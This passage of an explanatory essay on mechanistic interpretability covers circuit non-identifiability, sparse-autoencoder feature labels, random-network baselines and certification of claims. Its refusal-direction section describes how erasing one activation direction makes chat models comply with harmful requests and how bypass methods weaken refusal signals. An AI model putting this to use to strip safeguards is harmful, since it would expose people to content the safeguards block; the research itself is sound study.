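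A larger sample reduces estimation error but does not resolve non-identifiability, which the paper traces to two causes. The first is underspecification, where many explanations fit the evidence because they are flexible and the evidence is limited. Probes are the usual example, and the remedy is to permit fewer kinds of explanation. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways, each enough to produce the behaviour. The remedy is a richer set of interventions.

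The paper illustrates overdetermination with a tiny network in which two units, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, we set everything outside it to 0.

| Circuit | Correct on ordinary inputs? | Predicted output for X = 0 if we set A to 1 | Predicted output for X = 0 if we set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | yes | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | yes | 0 | 1 |
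| A and B | yes | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary inputs can't distinguish the three circuits. Choosing the smallest excludes the only complete circuit and leaves a tie between A and B, which no preference for simplicity can break because the two units are exact copies. The interventions do identify the complete circuit, because the real network outputs 1 in both cases and only the circuit with both units does the same.

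More interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. But we knew which interventions to try in this network, and in a large network finding them is usually the hard part.

Against results that would also appear in a random network, the paper proposes a statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and compute

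p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applies this test to probes of the language model BERT. At every layer, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes of 100 random copies. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but the test measures what training added, and much of this information is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

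Passing it doesn't make an explanation unique, because two incompatible explanations can both fit the trained network much better than any random one.

### Realists, pragmatists and pluralists

Whether non-unique identifications are a problem depends partly on what one expects from an explanation. Realists hold that a trained network runs a particular algorithm, whether or not anybody can find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a version of this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network which generalises to new data must have learned structure from its training data. They call the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of that structure its "ur-explanation", and hold that it is unique. On their account, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer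 by layer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts one that Hilary Putnam made famous in the philosophy of science. If scientific theories weren't at least roughly true, their success in predicting new observations would be a miracle. Likewise, a network's success on new data would be a miracle if nothing inside it corresponded to the world. They also apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

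This is a good reason to believe that a successful explanation is at least partly right. It is a much weaker reason to believe all of it when an incompatible explanation has been equally successful, because at least one of the two must then have succeeded without being entirely true. A realist can reply that finer tests would tell them apart, as swapping h₂ did in the XOR network. That may often be true, but someone has to find the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that even if there is one true algorithm, realists need evidence that singles it out.

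Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people to predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues see this attitude in the dispute over the interpretability illusion, where Zhengxuan Wu's group replied to Makelov's group partly by saying that their explanations still served these purposes. Someone who only wants to flip the output of an XOR network can use any of the 159 matches, but she can't report that a particular unit *is* the AND gate. She can report only that treating it as one works for her purpose. That may be a real discovery about how to control the network, but it is a weaker claim about the network's mechanism.

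Pluralists think complicated things need several explanations, because people ask different questions and simplify in different ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this despite their realism. They write that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what she wants to do. For example, someone who wants to steer a model may be satisfied with a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They also quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that a network can be interpreted only "at a given scale of precision".

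Pluralism explains why descriptions at different levels of detail can all be true, but it doesn't account for the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues held the question and the kind of simplification fixed and still found thousands of answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reasonably suggests that researchers are free to choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, but that which explanations then fit best is a fact about the network. If several fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

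### What rival identifications have in common

If researchers do report all of them, one can ask what the survivors agree on, and whether that could have turned out false.

In the network with two copies of X, circuits A and B both imply that a single unit is enough. Together with the interventions, this supports the claim that the network has two sufficient pathways. The claim makes the risky predictions that disabling either unit alone should change nothing and that disabling both should destroy the behaviour. It would be false of a network with only one pathway. Real redundancy therefore refutes the claim that A is *the* mechanism, but finding it is a discovery with practical consequences. If someone disables only one pathway to remove a dangerous behaviour, the model will still have it. Language models do contain such redundancy. Yavuz recounts that Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup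 heads for the names task in GPT-2 small, which take over when researchers disable the main ones.

The Pythia circuits share a core of connections that produces nearly all of their effect. The other connections vary between circuits, which undermines claims about particular ones, such as the claim that one specialises in rare words, but not the claim about the core. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections found in most runs.

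In other cases, rival accounts predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run yet. This was true of the two accounts of how Llama adds months until Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between tasks. Both accounts included the finding that layer 18 combines the month and the shift. That was already a discovery before the experiment, which was needed only to choose between the accounts.

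Non-uniqueness is damaging when the analyses that fit the evidence agree on almost nothing new. If one defensible analysis places a behaviour in the early layers and another places it in the late layers, they may agree only that the model can do the task, which everybody already knew. The same would be true of the XOR interpretations if no further intervention could narrow them down. If two accounts agreed about every possible intervention on the network, they could differ only in notation, not about what the network does, since the weights determine nothing else about its behaviour.

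Mahale proposes measuring the problem before anyone relies on a circuit. Analysts would list every setting they could defend, run them all, and report the percentage of settings that lead to the most common statement. For GPT-2 small and the names task, this was 41%, below the 80% required by the most lenient of Mahale's standards.

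## Identifying a feature with a human concept

Mahale used fixed rules to turn circuits into statements. For features found with a sparse autoencoder, a language model usually writes the statement as a label, such as "mentions of coffee". The autoencoder's dictionary can hold millions of features, so people check only a few of the labels. A claim like "this feature is the Golden Gate Bridge" can be wrong because the label describes the feature badly, or because the feature reflects how the dictionary was made more than it reflects the model.

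### When a label only restates

The Golden Gate Bridge example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024). The Anthropic team trained three dictionaries, the largest with about 34 million features, on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They interpreted a feature by looking at the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. For one feature, essentially all of these texts were about the bridge.

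If "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" means only "the feature whose top 20 texts mention the bridge", those 20 texts can't be evidence for the label, because they define it. The label is more informative if it also covers texts nobody has looked at yet, or what the model does when the feature is active. It then relates the network to something outside the weights and could be false.

Templeton and colleagues tested the label "Golden Gate Bridge" for one feature by checking which inputs activated it and by changing its value. They gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, with any bracketed English removed. In every example they show, this feature was more active on average than any other. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the dictionary only on text. They then fixed the feature at ten times its highest recorded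 value during an ordinary conversation, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This result could have contradicted the label, because they had chosen the label by looking only at texts where the feature was active and then intervened where it was inactive. However, the feature never reaches ten times its maximum by itself, so the intervention is better evidence of how later layers can use this direction than of how they normally use it.

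Such tests can also correct a label. Another feature responded to a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a piece of Python code. That example fits the labels "Python mistakes", "typing errors" and "errors in code" equally well. The feature also responded to the same misspelling in C and Scheme code, which counts against the first label, and it ignored "rihgt" in an English sentence, which counts against the second. It did respond to division by zero and to functions with invalid inputs, and Templeton and colleagues settled on "errors in code".

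### Precision and recall

Suppose a feature labelled "coffee" fires on 100 texts in a sample of 100,000, and 90 of those 100 are about coffee. The whole sample contains 1,000 texts about coffee. Precision is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label, here 90/100 = 0.9. Recall is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, here 90/1,000 = 0.09.

The label "coffee" isn't useless, because learning that the feature fired raises the probability that a text is about coffee from 1% to 90%. But learning that it didn't fire only lowers the probability from 1% to 0.91%. A narrower label may describe the feature better:

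| Label | Texts that fit the label | Of these, texts where the feature fires | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1,000 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Ordering coffee in a café | 95 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

A labeller who reads only the 100 texts where the feature fires will prefer "coffee", since it fits five more of them. The labeller won't see the 910 coffee texts where the feature did not fire. Adding some texts where it did not fire to the test may not help either. In a random sample of 50 such texts, we can expect fewer than one to be about coffee, and there is a 63% chance that none will be.

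Templeton and colleagues measured something close to precision. For each of four features, they took about 1,000 activations and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the text matched the feature's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The text almost always matched when the activation was strong, but matched less well when it was weak. The bridge feature, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Counting only strong activations therefore improves precision but lowers recall. If the 40 strongest activations of our coffee feature were all on coffee texts, precision would rise to 1 and recall would fall to 0.04.

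The researchers had chosen the four features because they were easy to interpret, so the grades don't show how good a typical label is. Apart from checks like the one with Wikipedia, they mostly didn't measure recall. This is difficult because it's hard to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. A feature may also stand for something narrower than its label, in which case it shouldn't activate on many of the texts the label suggests.

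### Information, use and misrepresentation

Precision and recall compare a feature with the texts that go into the model. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding asks more of a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
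2. Use: the system uses this information to do its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding takes these from existing philosophical theories and describes them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. We can apply all three to a feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled "addition".

The feature carries information about whether a function in a piece of code adds numbers. It is active on the name "bar" if the code defines "bar" as a function that adds, but not if "bar" multiplies. It is also active if "bar" only calls another function that adds, so it doesn't just detect plus signs.

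Showing that a model uses a feature requires a different kind of evidence, because a feature can be very active and have little effect on the output. In one example, the model had to complete "John feels" after John had said that he wanted to be alone. The two features with the greatest effect on the answer "sad" stood for wanting to be alone and for sadness, but some of the most active features stood for the word "alone" and for "be" in the phrase "want to be". Templeton and colleagues therefore estimated how much the output would change if each feature were switched off. When the model worked out the result of code containing an addition, the addition feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effects.

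For misrepresentation, they gave the model a multiplication function with the inputs 1 and 2 and fixed the addition feature at five times its maximum. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returned the sum. This fits Harding's account, in which an incorrect representation leads the rest of the system to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. But the experimenters caused this mistake. To explain one of the model's own mistakes in this way, they would have to find a run in which the feature was wrongly active without their intervention.

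Harding includes the third condition because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of her hypothetical examples, a model wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025), however, argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representations doesn't need to mention error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes its own requirements for beliefs and calls the condition redundant for its purposes.

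It is hard to test whether a labelled feature can be wrong, because a labeller can widen any label until the feature is never wrong. Our coffee feature fired on ten texts that were not about coffee. If those ten were about hot chocolate, the feature may represent coffee and be wrong ten times, or it may represent "coffee or hot chocolate" and be right every time. The firings alone don't show which. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a related problem with the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information, on which a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Information in this sense can't be wrong, so a theory of representation has to explain error some other way. Harding explains it by what the rest of the system does. If the model goes on to treat the hot chocolate as coffee, for instance by predicting the word "espresso", then the feature has misrepresented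 the text.

### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B, a model anyone can download, to try to reproduce Anthropic's results. They used published dictionaries with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and feature labels written by a language model.

The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. It was more active in sentences more closely related to coffee. Strengthening the feature changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

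A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it also responded to "coffin", because it was responding to the token "coff". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the", which it normally continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the feature, the model wrote about a casket instead. It still treated the scene as a funeral, so there is no sign that the feature had made it confuse coffins with coffee. The feature seems to represent the token correctly, and the label is wrong. A feature labelled "Morocco" likewise responded to "morsel" and "morals".

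These labels were false, so they can't have been trivial. Each implied something about texts the labeller hadn't seen, and a few new words were enough to show it was wrong.

Other labels were too vague to separate one feature from another. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee, including "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that should fit it better than they fit the other four. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. One of the five features, labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", responded to whatever came after "cup of" or "drank", including poison, but not to the word "coffee" by itself.

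A label can also have high recall and almost no precision. A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens. If one token in a thousand came from a discussion of climate change, the feature's precision would be at most about 0.1%, even if it were active on every such token.

Steering was unreliable too. When Ronge and colleagues slightly strengthened a tennis feature, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. It changed to tennis only when they strengthened the feature further. Strengthening a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird.

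The study doesn't show how common such failures are, because Ronge and colleagues selected their examples and tested one model. They reply that even a few easily found failures are concerning if people are to rely on these methods for safety. This is a good argument against trusting untested labels, but it doesn't count against labels that have passed tests like those applied to the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

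### Features of random networks

A feature's label can pass a test without describing anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the original weights, and in another they used the weights from before training.

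A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per dictionary. To score a label, Heap and colleagues marked tokens in texts and asked the model to judge, from the label alone, whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

| Measure | Does it separate trained from random models? |
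|---|---|
| How well labels predict which tokens activate a feature | Often not, especially in larger models |
| How accurately the dictionary rebuilds the activations | Often not |
| How widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens | Yes, especially in later layers |

The labels scored lower for random versions of the smallest models than for trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Another common measure is how much worse a model predicts text when researchers replace its activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. This measure isn't useful for comparing random and trained models, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

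Some features fail the labelling test. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model new random noise for every token, so the input for "coffee" was different each time the word appeared. The labels scored close to chance. In the random networks, by contrast, a word's input is the same every time, and much of that regularity survives the random layers, as it did with the BERT probes.

A little algebra shows how. Suppose the activations x are a sum of a few directions from a long list, which we can write as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are 0. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

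Wx = (WD)z

If an input is a sum of a few columns of a matrix D, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives a sum of equally few columns of WD. The random matrix can therefore scramble the directions without making the sum less sparse, which leaves sparse structure for a sparse autoencoder to find. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. Heap and colleagues found signs in small simulations that random networks may make their inputs sparser, but they leave open whether this matters more than the sparsity already in the inputs.

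The third measure in the table is the entropy of a feature's activity:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the activity that falls on token t. A feature that is active only on "coffee" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on four different tokens has 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random models, it stayed lower and didn't rise in this way. But entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly, because the control with random noise had high entropy throughout.

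A feature in a network with random weights may be correctly labelled "the word coffee". The label describes the input text, but it is trivial as a claim about what training produced. Heap and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may well find more than such features in trained models. A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in Chinese text, Russian text and pictures is a much better candidate for something learned in training, since random weights give no reason to expect such different inputs to activate the same direction.

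### Dictionary size and random seeds

Even in a trained model, the features researchers find depend on the dictionary. Anthropic's smallest dictionary, with about a million features, had one for San Francisco. The dictionary with four million had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Larger dictionaries also include rarer concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the data. They estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The missing borough features therefore reflect the dictionary's size rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

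In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries get closer to a final list of basic features. When they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some added information the smaller dictionary had lacked, so the smaller one was incomplete. But when they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, many features broke down into simpler parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, was a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

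The dictionary's training goal can produce such combinations. Suppose a model stores colour and shape along two directions at right angles, and a blue square has a value of 1 on both "blue" and "square". With these two entries, the dictionary's sparsity penalty for a blue square is 1 + 1 = 2. An entry pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activations with a single coefficient of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. If blue squares are common and the dictionary has spare entries, training will favour a separate entry for them. The label "blue square" could then have perfect precision and recall, and strengthening the entry could make the model write about blue squares, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the model has a separate unit for them.

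In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in the random seed used in training. They report that dictionaries with about 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. Dictionaries trained with the kind of sparsity penalty Anthropic used were more consistent across seeds than those that allow a fixed number of active features, the kind Heap and colleagues mainly used. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

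A feature found with only one seed may still have a correct label. The way researchers found a direction doesn't affect whether it responds to coffee in the texts or whether strengthening it makes the model mention coffee. Seed dependence does undermine claims about the whole list of features, such as "the model has five coffee features". It also weakens any argument that a concept must be important to the model because researchers found a feature for it.

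### The refusal direction

Researchers can also start with a concept and look for a direction that matches it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues did this for refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones, which gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position they considered. They then chose a candidate that worked well in two tests, erasing it to make the model comply with harmful requests and adding it to make the model refuse harmless ones.

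Arditi and colleagues selected the direction partly for its effect on refusals, so calling it a refusal direction restates some of what they selected for. But the selection didn't guarantee that any single direction would pass both tests, that it would work on new requests, or that erasing it would leave the model's other abilities largely intact. They found all of this in model after model, so the identification was informative as a claim about how the models use the direction.

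The title also says that there is a *single* direction, which later work has contradicted. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by optimising their effects directly. They found several that control refusal, as well as cones, which are ranges of directions, in which every direction controls it.

A cone doesn't have to contain several mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever two activations add up to more than 1. Harmful requests give (1, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0), so the difference between the averages points along the diagonal. Erasing the diagonal turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), and the model complies. But erasing only the first activation leaves (0, 1), which adds up to 1, so the model complies then too. If we erase the direction at an angle θ from the first axis, the remaining sum is

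1 − sin 2θ

which is never above 1 for angles from 0° to 90°. Adding 2 units along any of these directions also makes the model refuse a harmless request. Infinitely many directions therefore pass both tests, including two at right angles to each other, although the model computes only one sum.

Wollschläger and colleagues likewise warn that directions at right angles need not be independent. They looked for directions where erasing one leaves the activity along the other unchanged, and found some for refusal as well. This is stronger evidence against a single refusal direction than the cones are.

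A different challenge concerned the word "refusal". The original method compares harmful requests with harmless ones, and since chat models usually refuse the harmful ones, the resulting direction could stand for harmfulness, refusal, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a separate refusal direction at the end of the whole prompt. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction led the model to treat harmless requests as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction made it refuse, mostly without changing whether it classified the request as harmful. Some methods of bypassing a model's safeguards weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

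The later papers did not overturn the original intervention, but they revised the claims about whether there is only one refusal direction and what that direction represents. Researchers can still use the 2024 direction to switch off refusals, but it is not a reliable way to tell whether a model recognises a request as harmful.

### Finding or imposing a category

In the examples so far, a better label could replace the failed one, as "the token 'coff'" replaced "coffee". But some features may match no human concept at all. Ronge and colleagues cite the philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben, who argues that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. He bases this on research into adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. It is an open question whether people could come to understand the non-human concepts.

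A feature can be "non-human" in several senses. It may have no everyday word, though anyone can understand a description such as "whatever comes after 'cup of' or 'drank'". The units that Llama uses for addition register remainders after division by numbers such as 20 or 50, which few people would think of when they add, though a mathematician can describe them exactly. A feature might also respond to thousands of texts that nobody could describe more briefly than by listing them. It is hard to show that a feature belongs to this last group, because people may not have looked for a description in the right terms. For example, the networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once until someone listed the numbers in a different order.

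A feature's label may describe a category that exists in the network or impose one on it. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, points out that if networks learn real patterns, different architectures should converge on them. The same reasoning applies to dictionaries, and the results from different seeds suggest that only some features can be found repeatedly. Culcu also classified five machine learning papers by their philosophical assumptions. Three treated structure in networks as something people construct, and none took the realist view that it exists independently in nature. Five papers classified by one person are weak evidence about the field, and none of them was about sparse autoencoders.

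Williams and colleagues think a network can have more than one correct decomposition, so they don't treat feature splitting as proof that researchers impose the categories by choosing the size of the dictionary. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without having to decide which is the real level, and a model could similarly contain both a broad pattern for San Francisco and narrower ones within it. Williams and colleagues would judge each decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention.

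Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, add a limit to this freedom. They distinguish the resolution that researchers choose, for instance through the size of a dictionary, from the finest scale at which the network has learned structure. With a larger dictionary, a feature for scientists may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, and a still larger one might split these further. They argue that a description can be coarser than the network's own distinctions but shouldn't be finer. They propose methods from physics for finding the network's finest scale, but so far this is a research programme and not a working test.

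A more modest test of a particular label is the causal standard that groups H₁ with H₂ in the pair-comparing network. If each of the eleven San Francisco features changes the model's output differently on new texts, the model distinguishes what the labels distinguish. If all eleven have the same effects, the boundaries between them come from the dictionary. Steering alone could mislead, as it did with parasite features, so the differences should also appear when researchers switch the features off in texts where they are naturally active.

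## Predicting and controlling behaviour beyond the cases studied

Checking a feature's label on new texts tests the label against evidence that played no part in choosing it. One could generalise this and call an identification informative if it predicts something that researchers did not use to make it. This criterion excludes labels that only restate how researchers picked an item out, because such labels predict nothing. It also fits what most people want from interpretability, which is to know how a model will behave on untried inputs.

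### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues defend a version of this criterion. They hold that a network implements an algorithm even if the two match only under a contrived alignment map, because the match gives control. Someone who knows the map can change the network's state and get the output the algorithm would give. They find it hard to imagine what more we could demand if we wanted to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one moment.

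Researchers see a small sample of a network's behaviour and almost always want to know about the rest. They may also want to know what the network will do after further training. A task such as summarising a text is open-ended, so nobody can list all its possible inputs. For these purposes, Geiger and colleagues argue, a match explains a network's success only if it carries over to cases outside the original study.

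They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If she uses the two-comparison algorithm, she should also succeed with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the state that researchers took to represent "same" represents, at best, sameness within a limited range of objects.

For a map to predict behaviour on new inputs, the network has to fit those inputs into its old algorithm without help. A map that works as a lookup table gives no reason to expect that the network will do so, since the map's maker had to supply an entry for each case. The same is true of the map that turns the answer-copying circuit into the two-comparison algorithm. Geiger and colleagues expect better predictions from maps that use parts "native to how the system works". They don't offer a way to recognise such parts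 in advance, and they think the right restrictions on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. So researchers have to make predictions with a map and see how many come true.

### A limit that the algorithm leaves out

An algorithm can match a network without contrivance and still predict its behaviour badly. The hand-made pair-comparing network matches its algorithm without any rotation, yet it gives the wrong answer when one non-zero difference is more than 199 times the other. For the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 200), the network outputs 0.01, which means "different", while the algorithm outputs "same".

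The limit of 199 depends on the weight 0.99. Write w for this weight, d for the larger difference and e for the smaller. The value before the last ReLU is d(1 − w) − e(1 + w), so two unequal pairs get the wrong answer when

d/e > (1 + w)/(1 − w)

| w | Largest ratio the network gets right | Output when one pair is equal and the other differs by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.01 |
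| 0.999 | 1,999 | 0.001 |

A larger w raises the limit but brings the output for "different" closer to 0. At w = 1 that output is 0, so no choice of w gives the right answer for all numbers.

Nobody could predict this failure from the algorithm, because its variables record only whether each pair is equal, and the failure depends on how far apart the numbers are. A finer identification, that H₁ and H₂ add up to |x₁ − x₂|, keeps the size of the difference, so we can predict the failure from this and the later weights. The more memorable identification, "compares the pairs", is also true but leaves out the size of the difference.

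Random testing would probably miss the problem even with larger numbers. If each input is a whole number from 0 to 200, there are about 1.6 billion possible combinations of inputs. The network gets only 1,600 of them wrong, roughly one in a million.

### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Nobody can derive such a limit for a language model by hand. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing a mechanism at least helps to predict mistakes. The researchers located variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct using ordinary prompts, then changed the prompts and tried to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

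The study used five tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether an item's price lay between two others, which an algorithm can do by checking each bound separately. In another, it had to complete sentences with the right name. The other three were recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction to withhold knowledge about Harry Potter. Researchers know only part of the mechanism for these three.

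The changes did not alter the underlying question. For example, the team replaced dollars with lira, added typos or put the names in another language. Even so, the model made more mistakes, and rewording the sentences with names lowered its accuracy from 98% to 71%.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, puts interchange interventions to a new use: predicting whether the model's answer is correct. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question about lira. The researchers take the activity in the located part of the network and paste it into runs on several dollar questions the model got right. If those runs now give the answers the algorithm predicts, the model has probably handled the lira question in the usual way, and the researchers predict that its answer is correct. If the pasted activity has erratic effects, they predict a mistake.

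They compared this with two kinds of baseline. One was the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to the words of its answer. The other was a probe trained to recognise correct answers from activations, usually those at the last word of the prompt. They also trained the same kind of probe on the located variable. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gets 0.5. Where a method had several variants, the table lists the best.

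| Prompts | Confidence | Probe at the last word | Probe at the located variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, ordinary | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, other currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Names, ordinary | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.999 |
| Names, other language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Multiple choice, ordinary | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
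| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, ordinary | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

A researcher would have little reason to prefer the located variables on ordinary prompts. After the changes, counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings, and Huang and colleagues reported that it improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%.

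The two columns of probes give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in location. The probe at the located variable did better in all six changed settings for prices, names and facts. In the four settings for multiple choice and Harry Potter, the two probes were within 0.002 of each other. So knowing the location helped a probe only on the tasks whose mechanisms researchers knew most about.

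But these predictions are limited. The researchers have to run the model on the new prompt, and then several more times, before they can predict anything. They learn which answers to distrust, but can't tell beforehand which prompts will cause trouble. For prices and names, anyone who knows the algorithm could also work out the right answer and compare it with the model's. So the result is more valuable as evidence for the identifications than as a way of catching mistakes.

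### How far a test result reaches

People often conclude more from a successful intervention than it supports. Joshi and colleagues say that a researcher who changes a model's refusals can claim an effect under the conditions tested, but not that it will extend to new ways of tricking the model. Likewise, a direction that steers behaviour is a "control handle", which may or may not be a variable the model itself uses. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question.

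How precise an identification must be also depends on its purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classifying inputs only requires preserving which side of a line each input falls on. Steering a concept requires the whole subspace that holds it, separated from other concepts, and editing one piece of knowledge requires isolating a single element.

In 2025, Neel Nanda and others proposed a more pragmatic approach, which is to judge methods by how well they do on practical test tasks that stand in for the real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a prediction about the real goal only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would fail at that goal. For example, tests with 0s and 1s can't distinguish a network that compares any numbers from one with a limit of 199 to 1. The reply gives pragmatists a reason to choose tasks on which rival explanations predict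 different results, but it doesn't show that they should stop using test tasks.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) proposes making the range of a claim part of the claim. The researcher first declares which inputs X and interventions I it covers, and then estimates the average score

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where Y is between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the network and its simplified description give the same output. A certificate states that θ is above some threshold with, say, 95% confidence.

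Researchers often look at results as they arrive and stop when they like what they see, which makes ordinary error bars too optimistic. Asiaee's preferred method avoids this by imagining a gambler who bets against a proposed average m. After each score, her capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(Y − m)

where she chooses the stake λ before seeing the score. If m is the true average, she can't expect to gain, and the chance that her capital *ever* reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. If it does get there, the researcher can reject m, whenever she happened to look.

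Asiaee applied this to a network that reads handwritten digits. A reduced version kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In the test, each kept unit's value had probability p of being replaced by its value from another image. At p = 0.1, the best reduced version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. At p = 0.5, agreement fell to 68.9%. So whether the reduced network "preserves the mechanism" depends on how many units the tester replaces at once.

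Certificates also don't show which of several rival identifications is correct. For the names task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested circuits of between 3 and 13 attention heads. The smallest needed 110 samples to certify that it restored at least 90% of the behaviour on average, and the largest needed 102. Asiaee accepts that certification is about estimating a chosen quantity and doesn't settle whether the explanation captures the true causal structure. A certificate for the pair-comparing network on random numbers from 0 to 200 would correctly put its accuracy near 100% but reveal nothing about the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 200).

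### From location to control

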